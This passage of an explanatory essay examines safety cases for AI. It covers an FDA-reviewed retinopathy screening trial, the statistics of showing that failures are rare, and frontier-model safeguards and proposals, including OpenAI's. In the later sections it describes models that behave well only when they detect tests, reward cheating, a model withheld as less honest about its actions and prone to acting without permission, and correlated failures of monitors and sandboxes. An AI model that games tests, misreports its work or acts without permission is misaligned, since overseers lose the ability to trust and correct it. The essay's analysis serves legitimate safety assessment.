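| Part | Claim | Evidence or arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The program decides which adults with diabetes should see a specialist now | The trial tested this use, with ordinary clinic staff |
| Hazard: missed disease | Few patients who need a specialist go home without a referral | It found 173 of 198 |
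| Hazard: false alarm | Wrong referrals don't lead to wrong treatment | It cleared 556 of 621, and a specialist examines everyone it refers |
| Limits on use | Staff don't use it for people under 22, people already diagnosed with retinopathy, or other eye diseases | Staff training and a note to patients |
| Subgroups | It works about equally well for different patients | No significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex, race or ethnicity |
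| Fallback | Patients with unreadable photographs still get an examination | Staff refer them to a specialist |
| Monitoring | The clinic notices if accuracy falls | A specialist regrades a random sample of negative results |

The FDA's letter on the device similarly paired risks with safeguards. It listed false positives that lead to unnecessary procedures as a risk, and clinical testing and software verification among the safeguards. The regulation for this type of device, which Innolitics reproduces, requires the developer to base its software checks on a comprehensive hazard analysis.

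Setting out the case this way makes the weak rows, such as the subgroup claim, easier to find. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and if they had the disease as often as the rest, about three of them had it. The trial could easily have missed a large difference for this group.

The fallback matters because the program could not give a result for 33 people whose photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. The limits on use matter too, since patients may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. The program did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it was not designed to look for that.

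Monitoring has to include negative results because the clinic would otherwise hear only about false alarms. Specialists discover false alarms when they examine the referred patients, but patients whom the program wrongly clears go home without seeing a specialist. If a fifth of the clinic's patients have the disease, the trial's figures imply that about 3.4% of negative results are wrong. A random sample of 500 negative results should then contain about 17 errors, and 34 would be a clear warning.

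### How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

A few hundred patients were enough to show that the program finds roughly 87% of cases. A hospital would want to know that an insulin program almost never gives a dangerous dose, and showing that a failure is that rare takes far more tests.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

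(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The retinopathy program flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease. With so few patients, however, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 17%, so the trial can't rule out that the program misses one such patient in six.

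Good systems can also have trouble passing the test. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developers would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A system whose true failure rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the rate allowed, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

Only some tests count towards a particular claim. For example, only tests on patients with retinopathy can show that a program rarely misses the disease. If a fifth of patients have it, developers would have to examine 150,000 people to get 30,000 relevant trials. Old records can provide samples of roughly this size. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, tested another retinopathy program on 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 clinics. If a fifth of those patients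 had the disease, even this sample would be too small to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

### When good results stop applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that developers draw independent trials from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that someone can recognise a failure. Any of these assumptions can be false, and more trials of the same kind don't make up for a false one.

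Tests can be easier than real use. An almost identical version of the retinopathy program had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of photographs, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the laboratory study, the graders saw only the photographs given to the program, so they could not find disease outside the frame. Clinic staff with four hours of training also took worse photographs than experienced photographers did. A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss 3 in 100 diseased patients in the clinics, where it actually missed about 13 in 100.

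A program that tests well can also do worse when conditions change. Clouded lenses, for example, make the retina hard to photograph. In the trial, 48% of the people whose results the researchers could not analyse had clouded lenses or lenses nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose a program misses 10% of diseased patients with clear lenses and 40% of those with clouded ones. The same program would miss 13% of cases in a clinic where a tenth of diseased patients have clouded lenses, and 25% in a home for elderly people where half do.

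Updates change the program itself. The maker of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a separate study of the new version at eight primary-care practices in 2023. The researchers designed the study with advice from the FDA and registered their plan publicly, though 26 days after enrolment had begun. Repeating a trial is manageable for a product that changes every few years, but it would be very slow for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

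A learned function also lacks a full specification. Engineers can check a conventional dose calculator against the formula it is supposed to follow. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as retinopathy, which is why developers use machine learning to detect it. They compare the program's results with experts' readings instead, but those readings don't always match instrument measurements. In the trial, scans of retinal thickness revealed central swelling in 19 people, but the reading centre had identified only 6 of them from photographs. So whether the program has failed depends partly on which test the researchers treat as the truth.

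*Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes an approach from network security called zero trust, in which a system continuously checks every user, including those already inside the network. If an organisation applied this to AI, it would never treat a system's trustworthiness as settled. The clinic, for example, would have to keep regrading negative results for as long as it used the program.

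### The York method and the place of explanations

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, adapts safety cases to machine-learning components. It specifies the evidence developers should produce at each stage of developing a model, from managing the data through training to testing. It also provides argument patterns, which are standard arguments that developers fill in for their own system. Jia, McDermid and colleagues think approaches such as AMLAS set good objectives but don't explain in enough detail how to meet them (*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2022).

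Jia and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with explanations. They developed part of a safety case for a neural network that does the same job as the two ventilator networks McDermid and colleagues compared. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. The main claim in the safety case is therefore that the model meets its safety requirement of making a timely prediction. Supporting claims cover the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the testing, and each is broken down into narrower claims that are backed by evidence.

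They chose the neural network because it distinguished the two kinds of patient much better than models that people can read. Its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.81 for a decision tree. If a readable model had done about as well, they would have preferred it. Explanations then supplied evidence at three points.

| Claim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the requirement | Estimate how each training case affected a prediction | For one test patient, 3 of the 15 most harmful training cases were people who had needed the tube again within 48 hours |
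| The model relies on medically sensible information | DeepLIFT scores for each input | Sedation and oxygen supply ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence |
| The prediction is robust | Find small changes that reverse it | At least five inputs had to change for one patient |

The researchers used the first result to decide to leave the patients who needed the tube again out of the training data. They had trained one network with these patients and one without them. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready, and the influence scores suggested why. But the researchers had picked this test patient from cases where the two networks disagreed, so the result can't show which network is safer in general.

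The other two results are also limited. A model can use sensible inputs but combine them badly. The third result concerns only one patient, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, and a prediction that is hard to reverse is not always a good one. For example, a model that always recommended keeping the tube in would be perfectly robust, but it would not help anyone decide when to remove the tube.

The top claim uses "timely" without attaching a number, and no explanation can fix that. The performance evidence shows that the network beat other models, but not that it is good enough. The retinopathy trial, by contrast, had a target that the program could have missed. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but insufficient by themselves, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Their diagram leaves the claims about data and software correctness open,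 so a reviewer can see at a glance that the case is unfinished.

### Models without a fixed list of uses

A retinopathy program does one task, so its developers can test it on people who resemble its future patients. People use a single language model to write software, ask about medicines and run a business, and they will find uses that its developers never thought of. Nobody can draw a representative sample of those uses, so 30,000 successful tests don't establish a failure rate for the model as a whole.

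One way to avoid this problem is to write a safety case for a single use. An insurer that uses a language model to find the relevant clause in a policy could define the task, test the model on thousands of old claims and forbid other uses. The model is then a component of a narrower system, as in AMLAS. The insurer would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model, and the safety case would not cover other customers' uses of the model.

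Developers can also limit the case to the worst harms a model might cause, whatever people use it for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the arguments available for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. If a model is weak enough, developers can argue that it cannot cause a catastrophe and support this with tests for dangerous capabilities. For a more capable model, they have to argue that their safeguards would work or that the model would not use its abilities to do such harm. These arguments are harder to support, and the paper describes the methods for such cases as at an early stage.

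OpenAI now depends on safeguards for part of its argument. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) during training. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. It uses several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm.

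Layered safeguards could make it easier to demonstrate that failures are rare. Suppose a sandbox lets through one dangerous action in 100, and a monitor misses one in 100 of those. One dangerous action in 10,000 then escapes both, and developers could test each layer with hundreds of attempts instead of testing the combined system with 30,000. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If whatever gets an action past the sandbox also causes the monitor to miss it half of the time, one dangerous action in 200 escapes. The safety case would therefore need evidence about how the layers fail together, which is much harder to collect.

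Tests of these models have already missed important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The pause shows that the company was watching the model, but its earlier test results had poorly predicted how the model would behave in real use.

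A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports this worry from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but detects that all except 300 are tests, and always behaves well when it detects one. Only those 300 show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

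### OpenAI's proposal on safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

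The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical guidelines. Developers should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block a run
- have strong models attack the sandboxes, to find gaps
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- monitor runs live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically

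Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the proposal, adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. So the company's tests can stop a release, but this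 doesn't show how many faults they miss.

The blogger welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that they list known risks, so a developer could address every item and still be unprepared for a risk that isn't listed. The blogger also wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. Counting attempts would also make statistical sense, because they are more common than successes and so provide more data.

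### Outside checks

The FDA could have refused to authorise the retinopathy program, and a separate reading centre decided which patients had the disease. In OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, the reviewers are the company's own managers. OpenAI's later account adds an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI has also asked for outside rules. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised support for state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company's proposal for international standards is weaker. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that those standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. The blogger thezvi reports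 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds with various tests, including perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

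Outsiders would have trouble checking this measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

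The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor can do. If she only reads the company's safety case, she can find gaps in the argument but has to take the evidence on trust. To check the evidence, she needs to run her own tests on the model and see the logs of its failures. For the audit to protect anyone, she or a regulator also needs the power to stop a release.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

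A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to use or sell the system. Its staff may look for evidence in favour, stop when the document seems convincing, and play down the remaining doubts. A long, orderly document may then persuade reviewers much as a fluent explanation persuades users. If this objection is right, safety cases would win unearned trust from regulators instead of patients.

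The objection is a good reason not to accept a safety case just because it reads well. But a company that writes no safety case still has to decide whether to go ahead, and outsiders have less to criticise. In a structured case, a reviewer can point to claims that lack evidence, such as the open ones in Jia and colleagues' diagram. Some precautions also make it harder to write a one-sided case. The retinopathy researchers fixed their targets and locked the program before they knew the results. OpenAI asks in its guidelines for written dissents, in which people imagine how a run might go wrong.

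Dissent from employees is useful, but those employees depend on managers who want the run to go ahead. It would be better to pay independent reviewers to find the strongest case against the system and to publish their findings alongside the company's. If the reviewers lack access, time or the power to say no, the objection still applies, however well the company has structured its document.

### Evidence that the approach works for general-purpose models

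Developers could show that safety cases work for general-purpose models by making predictions that could prove wrong. Before each release, a developer would publish upper bounds on the rates of specified failures, such as an agent deleting files without permission. Outside monitors would then count those failures in a random sample of real use. If the developer gave 20 bounds at 95% confidence, no more than about one should turn out too low. Five or more would be strong evidence that the developer was overconfident in its methods, because if the bounds were independent, that many would be too low by chance only about once in 400 times.

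The monitors should also record serious failures that the safety case did not mention. Accurate rates for the listed failures would not be very reassuring if most of the harm came from uses nobody had considered. The share of serious incidents not listed in the safety case should fall over several releases.

Researchers could also test the reviewers by preparing 30 safety cases for real models and planting a serious flaw in half of them, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data or a model secretly trained to behave well only when tested. Reviewers who rejected 14 of the 15 flawed cases and few of the others would be useful. If they approved most of the flawed cases, a regulator should not rely on their approval.

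Even good test results would leave uncertainty about the rarest disasters. If society could tolerate a harmful action in at most one agent task in a million, developers would need about three million representative tasks without a failure to support a claim that a model meets that limit. At ten million tasks a day, the limit would still allow ten harmful actions a day. For harms that must not happen even once, developers would have to restrict what the model can access, because no feasible number of tests could show that it is safe without those restrictions.
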